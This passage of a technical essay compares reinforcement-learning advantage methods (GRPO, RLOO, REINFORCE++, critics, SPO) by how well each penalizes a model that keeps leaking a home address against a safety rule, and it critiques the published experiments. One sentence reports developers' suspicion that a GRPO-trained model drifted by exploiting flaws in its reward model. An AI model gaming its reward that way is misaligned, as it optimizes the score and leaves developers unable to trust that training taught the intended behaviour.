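In 2025, Liu and colleagues found that all five open-source PPO implementations they checked divided the loss by the response's length, contrary to PPO's definition. Dividing by length strengthens the push towards short answers with a positive advantage. If the Cohere team's software had the same flaw, the flaw may help explain PPO's very short answers, though the win rates alone aren't enough to confirm this.

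RLOO has since done well against GRPO, though apparently not because of its baseline. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching the web and reading pages. Replacing GRPO with RLOO clearly improved results over three runs. Using Dr. GRPO instead made no clear difference from GRPO, even though Dr. GRPO and RLOO have the same advantages up to a constant.

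Wan and colleagues conclude that RLOO did better because it updates the model once on each fresh batch, while their GRPO implementation keeps using samples from an older version of the model. The conclusion is plausible, but they reached it by elimination and did not report running GRPO on only fresh samples. The study also covers only one model and at most 320 training steps.

The same team found that for a considerable fraction of questions, every attempt was right or every attempt was wrong, so those questions gave no training signal under either RLOO or GRPO. The team therefore drew 256 attempts per question and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly between 2.5% and 10% of the time for the harder set, and between 2.5% and 50% for the easier one. This makes sense for research questions, because training can skip the ones the model can't yet answer. But for a safety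 rule, the same filter would remove the prompts on which the model breaks the rule most consistently.

### What RLOO costs

RLOO saves memory by not using a critic, but sampling takes longer because each prompt needs at least two completions. Although the model trains on all of them, a batch of fixed size covers fewer prompts, which Choi and colleagues found can make the gradient noisier.

The baseline is also noisy when k is small. If an exact baseline would leave the advantages with variance v, averaging k − 1 other rewards adds v/(k − 1), for a total of v · k/(k − 1). A group of two doubles the variance, a group of four adds a third, and a group of 64 adds less than 2%. In the toy model with two equally likely answers, a baseline of −5 moved the parameter by +2.5 on every sample. With RLOO and groups of two, the parameter doesn't move in the half of groups where both answers are the same,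 and it moves by +5 on each sample in the other half, so the average is still +2.5.

On prompts where the model rarely complies, this noise appears as long gaps between large updates. With p = 1%, k = 4 and c = 10, an exact baseline would be −9.9, and every violation would get an advantage of −0.1. Under RLOO, a violation gets an advantage of 0 about 97% of the time and usually −3.33 otherwise. These advantages also average −0.1, so the zeros need not bias the gradient.

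A larger penalty makes the rare updates larger but not more frequent. With c = 1,000, about 96% of the groups in this example still consist entirely of violations and contribute nothing. When a group contains one compliant completion, that completion gets an advantage of +1,000 and the three violations get −333 each. RLOO's advantages are limited only by the range of the rewards, unlike GRPO's standardized advantages.

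Developers therefore have to choose the scale of their rewards carefully. In *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) used RLOO to train models on mathematics, with 32 samples for each of two prompts per step. A correct answer scored 100, a wrong answer in the right format 10, and anything else 0. One correct answer among 31 well-formatted wrong ones would get an advantage of +90. If one wrong answer had the right format and the other 31 samples scored 0, it would get +10, so the model would learn the format from a prompt it couldn't solve. If all 32 were wrong but in the right format, every advantage would be 0.

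The optimizer partly compensates for the scale of the rewards. Adam, a common choice, divides each parameter's step by a running estimate of its recent gradient size, so multiplying every reward by 100 barely changes the step size. But Adam doesn't restore the balance between prompts in a batch. If helpfulness is worth one point and a violation is penalized by 1,000, a single violation on prompt B can outweigh everything the batch would have taught the model about being helpful. The running estimate then stays high for a while, which shrinks the steps that follow.

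## Does normalizing over the whole batch keep the signal?

GRPO and RLOO give prompt A's violations an advantage of zero because they compare each completion only with others for the same prompt. A whole-batch baseline also includes rewards from prompts where the model followed the rule, so the rewards for all four violations on prompt A can fall below it. *REINFORCE++* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) proposes two methods that use batch statistics, but only one keeps an absolute signal.

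### Two methods with almost the same name

Plain REINFORCE++ takes both the mean and the standard deviation from the batch:

A_i = (r_i − mean of all rewards in the batch) / (standard deviation of all rewards in the batch)

It works even with one completion per prompt, when there is no group to compare with. The other method, REINFORCE++ with baseline, needs several completions per prompt. It first subtracts the group's mean, as Dr. GRPO does, and takes only the standard deviation from the batch:

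A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (standard deviation of these differences over the batch)

The published formula also subtracts the batch mean of the differences, but that mean is always zero when the groups are equally large.

The example batch has five violations among its 16 completions, so its mean reward is −3.125 and its standard deviation is 4.64. Plain REINFORCE++ gives every violation −1.48 and every compliant completion +0.67, regardless of prompt. REINFORCE++ with baseline first subtracts the group mean from each reward, which leaves −7.5 for the violation and +2.5 for each compliant completion on prompt B, and zero for every completion on the other three prompts. The standard deviation of these differences over the batch is 2.17.

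| Completion | GRPO | RLOO | Plain REINFORCE++ | REINFORCE++ with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, every violation | 0 | 0 | −1.48 | 0 |
| Graded prompt A, worst and best | −1.41 and +1.41 | −0.27 and +0.27 | −1.53 and −1.44 | −0.09 and +0.09 |
| Prompt B, violation | −1.73 | −10.00 | −1.48 | −3.46 |
| Prompt B, each compliant completion | +0.58 | +3.33 | +0.67 | +1.15 |
| Prompts C and D, every completion | 0 | 0 | +0.67 | 0 |

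Plain REINFORCE++ therefore has an absolute signal. In the graded version, it makes all four leaks less likely, though it pushes the least bad one down slightly less. It also handles the helpful leak better than GRPO. When one of prompt A's leaks earns a point for helpfulness, that leak gets an advantage of −1.31 and the other three get −1.53, whereas GRPO gave the helpful leak +1.73.

REINFORCE++ with baseline has no absolute signal. Its advantages are RLOO's divided by a single number, 2.89 in this batch, so any advantage that is zero under RLOO stays zero.

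The shared name can mislead developers. In the Swift training library, the "reinforce_plus_plus" setting subtracts the group's mean first, according to Swift's documentation page *REINFORCE++*. A developer who chose it to keep training against prompt A's violations would get no training signal from them. Swift also has a GRPO option that subtracts the group's mean and divides by the standard deviation of the raw rewards across the batch. With that option, prompt B's violation gets −1.62 instead of −3.46, because the raw rewards also vary between prompts, and prompt A's completions still get 0.

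### The other prompts set the strength of the push

With only two possible rewards, GRPO's formula also applies to plain REINFORCE++, with the whole batch in place of the group. If v is the batch's share of violations, a violation gets an advantage of −√((1 − v)/v) and a compliant completion gets +√(v/(1 − v)).

| Share of violations in the batch | Advantage of each violation | Advantage of each compliant completion |
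|---|---|---|
| 1% | −9.95 | +0.10 |
| 10% | −3.00 | +0.33 |
| 31% (the example) | −1.48 | +0.67 |
| 50% | −1.00 | +1.00 |
| 90% | −0.33 | +3.00 |
| 100% | 0 | none present |

As with GRPO, the penalty size c cancels, so prompt A's violations still get −1.48 if c rises from 10 to 1,000. Hu and colleagues advise using rewards of −1 and 1 with the plain method instead of 0 and 1. By the same algebra, the two scales give identical advantages when there is no KL penalty. The choice can matter because the plain method subtracts a KL penalty from the reward before normalizing, and a gap of 2 between rewards is larger relative to that penalty than a gap of 1.

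A developer can strengthen the push on prompt A by changing the other prompts in the batch. If a team trains only on attacks that nearly always succeed, the batch behaves like one very large all-violation group, and its violations get almost no push. If all 16 completions leak the address and one of them is also helpful, plain REINFORCE++ gives the helpful leak an advantage of +3.87, which is worse than what GRPO does. Adding ordinary prompts, on which the model complies, restores the push against the leaks. But the compliant completions also get positive advantages, so part of each update reinforces what the model already does every time.

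Rare violations cause the opposite problem. GRPO's advantages can't exceed √(k − 1) in magnitude, and by the same argument, advantages normalized over a batch of N completions can't exceed √(N − 1), which is about 32 for a batch of 1,024. Hu and colleagues object to GRPO partly because its advantages can "explode" when a group's rewards are nearly equal, but their own methods allow much larger advantages than GRPO does. If prompt B's group were the only mixed one among 256 groups of four, REINFORCE++ with baseline would give its violation an advantage of −27.7, 16 times GRPO's −1.73.

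There is some evidence that this causes trouble in practice. In *Part I*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base models on mathematics problems, with 128 prompts per batch and eight answers per prompt. On easy problems, the answers soon became almost uniformly correct and the standard deviation of the rewards fell sharply. Training was more stable and effective without dividing by it. On hard problems, the rewards stayed spread out and the division made little difference. The text describes the mean in this test as batch-level, but the formula averages over the answers to one prompt, so it is unclear which method became unstable on the easy problems.

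Small batches add more randomness. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that many PPO-style implementations compute these statistics separately for each minibatch, a slice of the batch used for one update, and that the statistics are noisy when the slice is small. Under the plain method, each of prompt A's leaks would get −0.77 if the software paired prompt A with prompt B, but the same leaks would get −1.00 each if it paired prompt A with prompt C.

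### What comparing across prompts costs

The variance of the 16 rewards in the example is 21.5. Of this, 4.7 comes from differences between completions for the same prompt, all of them on prompt B. The other 16.8, or 78% of the total, comes from differences between the prompts' mean rewards. These differences show that prompt A is harder than prompts C and D, but they can't be used to tell which completion for a prompt was better.

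Both versions of REINFORCE++ scale the advantages so that their average square is 1. In the plain version, differences between prompts account for 78% of that average, which leaves less for differences between completions of prompt B. The gap in advantage between prompt B's violation and its compliant completions is 2.16 in the plain version and 4.62 in the version with baseline. A baseline that doesn't depend on the completion doesn't change the expected gradient, so the differences between prompts mostly add noise to the gradient from a finite batch.

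Subtracting the batch mean can also give a completion's advantage the wrong sign. This can't happen when every violation scores −10 and every compliant completion 0, because the mean lies between the two, but reward models seldom have the same zero point for every prompt. Suppose the reward model scores every answer to prompt C 8 points lower because of the prompt's subject. The batch mean falls to −5.125, and the four compliant answers to prompt C, at −8 each, now get an advantage of −0.63. Training makes them less likely even though they followed the rule. GRPO and RLOO avoid this because an offset shared by the whole group cancels.

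The opposite error is also possible. If prompt A's four completions reveal only the street and lose 4 points each, while every other completion in the batch reveals the full address, the batch mean is −8.5. All four partial leaks get an advantage of +1.73. A developer who relies on the plain method for an absolute signal therefore needs rewards that mean the same thing on every prompt and a batch that isn't full of worse violations.

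In a plain policy gradient, a wrong sign caused by a prompt-wide offset averages out over many samples because baselines leave the gradient unbiased. It may not once PPO's clipping takes effect, because clipping treats positive and negative advantages differently. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2026) make this point in *SeeUPO* about agents that act over several turns, where a baseline computed for the start of a task can be far off by a later turn. In their example, a good action has a true advantage of +2 and a bad one −5, but the baseline is 10 too low, so the estimates are +12 and +5. Clipping then lets the bad action's probability rise to 1.2 times its old value, whereas with the correct sign it would let the probability fall to 0.8 times that value.

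In this example, the wrong sign slows the improvement but doesn't reverse it, so *SeeUPO* goes too far when it concludes that the update makes the model worse. The two actions' probabilities must add up to one, so they can't both rise, and the good action still has the larger estimate. If the good action starts at 10%, maximizing the clipped objective raises it to 28% with the correct advantages and to 12% with the shifted ones. A batch mean creates the same kind of offset between prompts, so plain REINFORCE++ could improve more slowly for the same reason whenever it takes several steps on the same samples.

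### Why one divisor is safer than many

Both versions of REINFORCE++ divide every advantage in the batch by the same number, which changes the size of the update but not its direction. GRPO divides each group's advantages by that group's own standard deviation, which changes the prompts' relative weights and so can change the update's direction.

Suppose prompt C also produces one violation in four samples, but the rule is minor and the penalty is 1 instead of 10. GRPO gives both violations an advantage of −1.73. REINFORCE++ with baseline gives the leak −3.45 and the minor violation −0.34, which keeps the ten-to-one ratio between the penalties. This is probably the most useful property of a batch-level standard deviation for a developer whose rules differ in importance.

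*SeeUPO* also gives a theoretical reason to prefer a single divisor for the whole batch. A known proof shows that, with exact advantages, each PPO update leaves the model at least as good as before. The proof treats clipping as a penalty for moving away from the old model and requires that this penalty never be negative. A separate divisor for each prompt can make it negative, so the proof no longer applies. A single divisor avoids the problem because multiplying the whole objective by a positive number doesn't move its maximum.

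Separate divisors matter only because all prompts share the same parameters. If the model could adjust its answers to each prompt independently, dividing one prompt's objective by its own positive number wouldn't move that prompt's maximum either. With shared parameters, improving the answers to one prompt can worsen the answers to another, and the divisors affect how much each prompt counts in that tradeoff.

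*SeeUPO* also treats subtracting the batch mean as harmless. That is correct for its own algorithm, which has already subtracted the group means, so the batch mean is zero. It isn't correct for plain REINFORCE++, where subtracting the batch mean can change the sign of an advantage, and the clipping depends on that sign.

### The proof that GRPO's advantages are biased

Hu and colleagues have a separate objection to the group's standard deviation. They model each reward for a prompt as the prompt's true value plus independent Gaussian noise ε_i, so ε_i is the true advantage of completion i. They ask whether GRPO's estimate equals ε_i on average.

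Subtracting the group's mean leaves (1 − 1/k) · ε_i on average, which is the same harmless shrinkage as in Dr. GRPO. The standard deviation is the real difficulty, because the completion's own reward is part of it. For a given ε_i, the expected square of the group's standard deviation is

(k − 1)/k² · (ε_i² + (k − 1) · σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the noise. The further a reward lies from the prompt's value, the larger the number that GRPO tends to divide it by. With groups of four and σ = 1, the square root of this expression is 0.75 for a completion exactly at the prompt's value and 1.5 for one that is three standard deviations away. An exceptional completion thus loses about half its weight relative to an ordinary one.

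This proof defines bias so strictly that even dividing by a perfectly known σ would count as biased, because ε_i/σ differs from ε_i unless σ is 1. Batch-level normalization would therefore fail the same test. The proof does support the narrower claim that in a large batch, one completion's reward barely affects the divisor, so the division rescales the advantages without distorting them. The exact figures don't carry over to the example, because rewards of 0 and −10 aren't Gaussian, but GRPO's divisor still depends on the completion's own reward there.

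The proof also considers only one prompt. Hu and colleagues extend it to batches by noting that the batch's mean and standard deviation approach constants as the batch grows. But each prompt has its own value, and plain REINFORCE++ subtracts the average of those values. The advantage it computes for a completion therefore includes an extra term for how hard the prompt is, and never approaches the true advantage, however large the batch. On prompt A, that term is nearly the whole signal.

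### The REINFORCE++ experiments

Hu and colleagues tested the plain method in most of their experiments. In the first, they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model on 20,000 varied prompts, with a reward model fitted to about 700,000 human preference pairs, and scored the results on Chat-Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests:

| Method | Completions per prompt | Score | Average length in tokens |
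|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4 | 46.8 | 860 |
| Plain REINFORCE++ | 1 | 46.7 | 832 |
| ReMax | 2 | 45.1 | 805 |
| RLOO | 4 | 44.6 | 866 |

Plain REINFORCE++ matched GRPO with one completion per prompt instead of four, a useful reduction if the result holds up. Its developers also stress its higher score per token, but the score per token is practically the same for ReMax (0.0560 against 0.0561), which uses the reward of the model's single most predictable answer as the baseline. GRPO's model drifted further from its starting point during training, and the developers suspect that it was exploiting flaws in the reward model, but the nearly equal final scores give little support for this.

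The most dramatic result comes from a deliberately tiny training set, the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The test was the 2025 edition:

| Method | Training questions, one attempt | Test questions, one attempt | Test questions, 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Plain REINFORCE++ | 71.0 | 2.5 | 40.0 |

Hu and colleagues call this catastrophic overfitting by GRPO. The plain method had reached only 71% on the training questions, so part of the difference may come from its slower learning. A comparison at equal training accuracy would have been fairer. A success rate of 2.5% is also less than one question out of 30.

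GRPO's 0.4 is strange as a percentage, because a single round of 16 attempts at each of 30 questions gives either 0% or at least 3.3%. If both of GRPO's test figures were fractions, they would be compatible with 2.5% and 40%, which are exactly REINFORCE++'s results. That may be a coincidence, and the paper's discussion clearly treats GRPO's figures as percentages, but the result needs replication before anyone relies on it.

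Two further comparisons used larger tasks. On Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which some people always lie and others always tell the truth, GRPO was competitive with two or three people. The plain method did better with four or more, and its average was 62.1 against GRPO's 55.7. The differences were small for a Qwen2.5-Math base model trained on MATH problems. The plain method led on AIME 2024 (21.04 against 18.96) and AMC 2023 (60.47 against 59.22), while GRPO led on MATH-500 (73.00 against 72.00). The gap on AIME is again less than one question, and the tables give no error bars.

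The last experiment tested REINFORCE++ with baseline on an agent that solves mathematics problems by writing and running Python code. The method averaged 24.10% over five competitions, compared with 22.58% for GRPO and 21.85% for PPO. AIME 2025 accounts for about 70% of the lead over GRPO, and the average lead on the other four competitions is 0.6 points. The two methods also used different KL penalties, so the choice of standard deviation may not explain the whole lead.

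None of these experiments isolates the effect of the absolute signal. Plain REINFORCE++ differs from GRPO in both the mean and the standard deviation it uses, so its better results could come from either. A test would have to compare plain REINFORCE++ to REINFORCE++ with baseline on the same task, with the same number of completions and KL penalty, and the paper has no such comparison.

### Which method did later studies test?

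Hu and colleagues cite three later papers as third-party validation of batch-level normalization. The largest, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), used more than 400,000 GPU-hours and produced a training recipe called ScaleRL. It compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, dividing by the batch's, and not dividing, using an 8-billion-parameter model with 48 mathematics prompts per batch and 16 answers to each. All three versions first subtract the prompt's own mean, so an all-failure group gets an advantage of zero in each.

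The results were similar, and the team chose the batch's standard deviation because they considered it theoretically sound and "marginally better". Hu and colleagues report the finding more strongly, saying that this choice was slightly better in both efficiency and final performance. Khatri and colleagues estimate from three repeated runs that the final success rate varies by about 0.02 by chance, so a marginal difference is weak evidence that one method is better.

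ScaleRL also excludes from the loss every prompt whose answers all get the same reward. Khatri and colleagues found that this raised the level at which performance plateaued. These prompts contributed no gradient anyway, but keeping them had diluted the batch average. ScaleRL therefore goes further than GRPO on prompt A and removes it from the update.

*Part I* tested both kinds of batch-level normalization. Its preferred recipe, Lite PPO, subtracts the group's mean and divides by the batch's standard deviation, which is again REINFORCE++ with baseline. On the 4- and 8-billion-parameter base models, dividing by the batch's standard deviation worked clearly better than dividing by the group's. But the team describes performance as unstable when the mean also came from the batch, as in plain REINFORCE++. Batch-level normalization improved more steadily with larger rewards, while group-level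 normalization was robust on every reward scale they tried.

That dependence on the size of the rewards is puzzling, because multiplying all the rewards by a constant changes neither kind of advantage. Something outside the formula must have caused it, perhaps chance differences between runs. Still, this is the closest any of the three papers comes to testing the absolute signal, and the result is unfavourable. The evidence also isn't wholly independent, since Jian Hu, the first author of *REINFORCE++*, also co-wrote this paper.

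The third paper, *DLER* (2025), trains models to give shorter answers by cutting off long ones. It combines "batch-wise reward normalization" with several other changes. The phrase could mean that both the mean and the standard deviation come from the batch, or only the standard deviation. On DeepSeek-R1-7B, batch-wise normalization alone lowered accuracy on AIME 2024, and the full recipe recovered the loss. The recipe also filters out prompts without a balanced training signal. That filter would discard an all-failure prompt under any normalization, so the recipe's success isn't evidence that a model can learn from such prompts.

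*Magistral* (2025), a report on the French company Mistral's reasoning models, compared GRPO with normalization over the group, normalization over the minibatch, and no normalization. It found no significant difference in performance or in the growth of answer length. The team chose the minibatch version because of earlier warnings that dividing by the group's standard deviation gives too much weight to very easy and very hard questions.

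*SeeUPO* ran a similar test on Qwen3-14B, with two benchmarks in which an agent completes tasks by calling software tools. All three versions subtracted the group's mean:

| Divisor | AppWorld | BFCL v4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.91 | 54.25 | 47.08 |
| Group's standard deviation | 62.35 | 58.20 | 60.28 |
| Batch's standard deviation | 63.60 | 58.00 | 60.80 |

The figures are average success rates over four attempts, in percent. Using either divisor helped a great deal on AppWorld, but the two differed by only half a percentage point on average. The version without a divisor did worst even though it keeps the theoretical guarantee, so the guarantee was a poor predictor of performance here.

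These studies give modest support for using a batch-level standard deviation but almost no support for using a batch-level mean, and the absolute signal comes entirely from the mean.

### The advice for batches with many failures

Hu and colleagues themselves recommend REINFORCE++ with baseline when many samples are void (uninformative or incorrect). Their main case is an agent that calls tools over several turns. They write that a high proportion of void samples can destabilize the agent's training, and that subtracting the group's mean makes training more stable by effectively filtering those samples out. They base this on the experience of open-source users and don't report a controlled test.

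This filter removes all-violation groups. For the sake of stability, the method's inventors advise giving up the absolute signal where it would act on the most completions. They recommend the plain method for general tasks in which a wide variety of prompts matters more than repeated attempts at each one. A batch for such tasks may well contain a few prompts like A among many on which the model complies, and the push against each violation is then strong. With one completion per prompt, however, there is no group mean to subtract, so a developer who found that push destabilizing would have to draw more samples or get the baseline elsewhere.

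## Does a learned critic keep the signal?

PPO gets its baseline from a critic, a second model that learns to predict rewards while the main model trains. On prompt A, the critic gives an absolute signal while its predictions are too optimistic. Once it learns that the model nearly always leaks the address there, another leak matches the prediction and the push against it almost disappears. Much recent work on critics is aimed at making them accurate sooner, which also shortens the time this signal lasts.

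### From predictions to advantages

The critic makes a new prediction after every token. Write s_t for the prompt plus everything the model has written before token t, and V(s_t) for the reward the critic predicts at that point. PPO usually turns these predictions into advantages by generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which dates from *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015). The calculation starts with how much each token changes the prediction:

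δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t)

Here r_t is 0 for every token except the last, which receives the completion's whole reward, and V is 0 once the completion has ended. If the critic predicts −2 before a token in the middle of an answer and −9 after it, then δ_t is −7. The token's advantage is the sum of this change and all later ones, with weights that shrink by a factor λ at each step:

A_t = δ_t + λ · δ_{t+1} + λ² · δ_{t+2} + …

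The simple case is λ = 1. Every prediction after V(s_t) then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these predictions cancel and leave the reward R minus the predicted value:

A_t = R − V(s_t)

Since V(s_t) doesn't depend on token t or anything after it, subtracting it adds no bias, even if the prediction is wrong. With a smaller λ, the critic's later predictions partly replace the actual reward. This can reduce variance, but errors in those predictions bias the gradient.

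After each batch, a regression step updates the critic to reduce the squared difference between V(s_t) and a target. When λ = 1, the target is the reward the completion received. A smaller λ adds the critic's own earlier predictions to the target, which is called bootstrapping.

### The push fades as the critic learns

Suppose λ is 1 and the critic has learned only the average reward of the example batch, −3.125. Each of prompt A's violations then has an advantage of −10 − (−3.125) = −6.875 at its first token. Plain REINFORCE++ gives the same number before it divides by the standard deviation. If the critic later predicts −9.5 for prompt A, the advantage shrinks to −0.5.

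| Critic's prediction for prompt A | Violation (−10) | Leak with a helpfulness point (−9) | Compliant answer (0), if one occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3.125 | −6.875 | −5.875 | +3.125 |
| −7.0 | −3.0 | −2.0 | +7.0 |
| −9.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +9.5 |
| −10.0 | 0 | +1.0 | +10.0 |
| −10.4 | +0.4 | +1.4 | +10.4 |

With a critic, the penalty thus depends on how far the reward falls below the prediction. As the critic learns to predict violations, it also gives a rare compliant answer a larger positive advantage. But once the prediction drops below −9, the helpful leak gets a positive advantage too, so the critic no longer discourages it. In the last row, the prediction is below the lowest possible reward, so training reinforces even an ordinary violation.

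If the critic is exactly right, it predicts −c · q, and every violation's advantage is −c · p. This advantage varies less than RLOO's but is no larger in magnitude on average. Any penalty beyond −c · p comes from the critic's error. When λ is 1, this error changes individual updates but not the expected gradient.

Raising the penalty c in the middle of a run would briefly make the advantage much more negative. If c goes from 10 to 1,000 while the critic still predicts −9.5, the next violation gets an advantage of −990.5. The advantage then shrinks again as the critic learns the new penalty.

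The critic can also learn to expect violations on a prompt it has never seen. ByteDance's *VAPO* paper (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) lists this generalization as a benefit of critics because it makes better use of each sample. But it is a drawback for a developer who wants an absolute signal, because the critic may already predict a leak on a new prompt that uses the same trick as prompt A. Training would then do little to discourage the first leak on that prompt.

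### Which tokens get the blame?

Unlike GRPO and RLOO, a critic can give the tokens in one completion different advantages, which may help even on a prompt where almost every completion is a violation. Suppose one of prompt A's leaks begins with a refusal and then changes course. Treating each part as a single step, the advantages might be:

| Part of the answer | Prediction before it | Prediction after it | Advantage, λ = 0 | Advantage, λ = 1 |
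|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't share home addresses," | −9.5 | −2.0 | +7.5 | −0.5 |
| "but since you're his sister," | −2.0 | −9.0 | −7.0 | −8.0 |
| "it's 14 Elm Street." | −9.0 | none (reward −10) | −1.0 | −1.0 |

The total surprise is only −0.5, but the words that turn the refusal into a leak get advantages of −7 or −8. The critic can locate the mistake because the refusal usually leads to a compliant answer. These numbers are consistent if about one answer in 16 begins with the refusal and all other openings lead to a leak. If answers that begin with the refusal also always ended in a leak, an accurate critic would predict −10 throughout, and every advantage in the table would be 0.

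Assigning blame token by token mainly reduces noise. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) proves that, with very large groups, GRPO recovers the same per-token credit on average, up to a scaling factor for each prompt. The pushes on tokens that don't affect the outcome cancel over many samples. However, a group of four will usually contain no compliant answer on prompt A, so GRPO gives no push. With a critic that has learned from earlier batches, a single leak can be used to discourage the change of course.

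### A critic without a network

A running average for each prompt can replace the second model. In *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, Xu and Ding (2025) propose SPO, which tracks how often the model succeeds on each training prompt. SPO draws one completion per prompt, subtracts the tracked success rate from the completion's reward, and then updates the rate.

The tracker keeps two numbers for each prompt, α for successes and β for failures. After a completion with reward r, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the update is

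α ← ρ · α + r

β ← ρ · β + (1 − r)

and the estimated success rate is α/(α + β). The factor ρ makes the tracker forget old results, and it forgets faster the more the model has changed since it last answered the prompt. Xu and Ding keep ρ between 0.875 and 0.96, which gives the tracker a memory of about 8 to 25 completions.

Suppose the model used to follow the rule on prompt A half the time but now violates it every time. If α and β both start at 4 and ρ is 0.875, the tracker changes as follows, with advantages multiplied by 10 to match the shared penalty.

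| Violations so far | α | β | Estimated compliance | Advantage of the next violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 50.0% | −5.00 |
| 1 | 3.50 | 4.50 | 43.8% | −4.38 |
| 2 | 3.06 | 4.94 | 38.3% | −3.83 |
| 5 | 2.05 | 5.95 | 25.6% | −2.56 |
| 10 | 1.05 | 6.95 | 13.2% | −1.32 |
| 20 | 0.28 | 7.72 | 3.5% | −0.35 |

The advantage halves in size about every five violations. Even if the model never complies again, the advantages add up to only −40, four times the penalty for one violation.

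A model that always violates the rule from the start gets no such push. SPO initializes each tracker with eight completions from the starting model. If all eight are violations, α starts at 0 and stays there until a compliant answer appears, so every violation's reward equals the estimate. SPO then normalizes the advantages across the batch by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. This can push prompt A's violations up or down, but only because of results on other prompts.

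SPO also samples prompts that always fail less often. Its sampling weight is √(v(1 − v)) + 0.05, where v is the prompt's estimated success rate. The weight is 0.55 for a prompt with a 50% success rate and 0.05 for one that always fails, so SPO samples the second one eleventh as often. Xu and Ding want to concentrate computation on prompts the model can learn from. Like the filter Wan and colleagues used, this weighting would neglect the prompts on which a model breaks a safety rule most consistently.

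Xu and Ding compared SPO with GRPO by training Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems with a Python interpreter. Both methods used 2,048 completions per step, from 2,048 prompts under SPO and 256 under GRPO. On five competition benchmarks, SPO's most common answer among 32 attempts was correct 63.8% of the time, against 60.4% for GRPO. But single attempts averaged 56.0% correct for SPO and 55.7% for GRPO, and GRPO was ahead on two of the five benchmarks. Single attempts matter more for a rule against leaks, because a majority vote can't undo a leak that a customer has already seen.

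During training, the share of GRPO's samples in groups where every sample got the same reward rose from about 60% to over 80%. A much smaller share of SPO's advantages were close to zero. Part of this difference probably comes from SPO's sampling weights, which keep prompts that always succeed or always fail out of most batches.

Xu and Ding also removed the tracker and only normalized the raw rewards over the batch, as plain REINFORCE++ does, and accuracy on the 2025 AIME fell severely. The raw rewards would have kept the absolute signal, penalizing every failure on an always-failing prompt, but any benefit from this was evidently smaller than the harm from the added noise. The test covers one model and one benchmark, with rewards for mathematics.

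### What goes wrong with a learned critic?

PPO came last in the Cohere team's comparison and slightly behind GRPO in the REINFORCE++ agent test. Critics are hard to train, and Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* that a critic essentially doubles the memory needed for training.

Developers often initialize the critic from a reward model, since both predict a number for a text. *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* (Yuan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can fail when a model writes out long reasoning before it answers. A reward model learns to rate finished responses and tends to rate unfinished ones low. The critic's prediction therefore rises as the response gets longer, even if the response isn't improving, and these rises give the early tokens positive advantages. In the paper's runs, the model's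 responses became much shorter and its accuracy fell.

The VC-PPO method first trains the critic on completions from the unchanged starting model. The critic's error falls quickly while it learns the range of the rewards, then more slowly as it learns which tokens help. By the main model's first update, the critic would probably already predict about −10 for prompt A. This would remove most of the initial gap between the reward and the critic's prediction on violations that the starting model already produces.

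Bootstrapping also weakens the penalty for earlier tokens. PPO commonly uses λ = 0.95, so the final prediction error has a weight of 0.95^100, or 0.006, for a token 100 steps earlier. If the critic predicts −3.125 throughout one of prompt A's leaks, the last token gets an advantage of −6.875, but the token 100 steps before it gets −0.04. Unless the critic has learned to predict the leak earlier in the answer, the words that led to it get almost none of the penalty.

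VC-PPO therefore sets λ to 1 when it trains the critic and uses a smaller λ for the main model's advantages. With answers of up to 8,000 tokens, it reached 41.9% on AIME problems, compared with 35.8% for GRPO and 5.6% for ordinary PPO. A version listed as using the same λ for both reached 29.4%. Three of its four reported results are identical to those of a run with both set to 1, so it may well be the same run. If so, its lower score would show that λ = 1 was too high for the main model, not that bootstrapping had harmed the critic.

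*Back to Basics* found the opposite, with λ = 1 giving the highest reward. Its dialogue answers were far shorter than these chains of reasoning, which may explain the disagreement. A longer answer contains more random token choices that can change the outcome, so there is more variance for a good critic to remove.

*VAPO* sets λ = 1 − 1/(αL), where L is the answer's length and α is a setting unrelated to SPO's tracker. The final change in prediction then has a weight of roughly e^(−1/α) at the first token, whatever the answer's length. *VAPO* uses an α of 0.05, which makes that weight about two billionths, so the signal at the start of a long answer still depends almost entirely on the critic's predictions. Hou and colleagues use 1.5, which raises the weight to 51%.

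The *VAPO* recipe reached 60% on the 2024 AIME with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, compared with 50% for DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. Without the critic's preliminary training, VAPO reached only 11%. Repeated sampling still helped a little even with a well-trained critic. The recipe samples each prompt 16 times, and accuracy fell to 55% with one sample per prompt.

Hou and colleagues designed SAO to train without groups. It takes one completion per prompt and trains on it as soon as it finishes. This suits agents, whose tasks vary greatly in length, because no completion has to wait for a slower one in its group. They update the critic twice for each update of the main model, and they freeze the critic's attention layers because those had produced unstable gradients. For tasks that call tools, SAO skips the tools' output when it computes advantages, since the model didn't write that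 text.

On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a Python tool, these choices gave the following accuracies:

| Baseline or change | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME |
|---|---|---|
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 |
| SAO with one critic update per step | 95.0 | 69.8 |
| SAO without frozen attention | 90.6 | 74.5 |
| GRPO with SAO's clipping | 93.5 | 70.8 |
| Mean of each prompt's last eight rewards | 79.8 | 55.3 |

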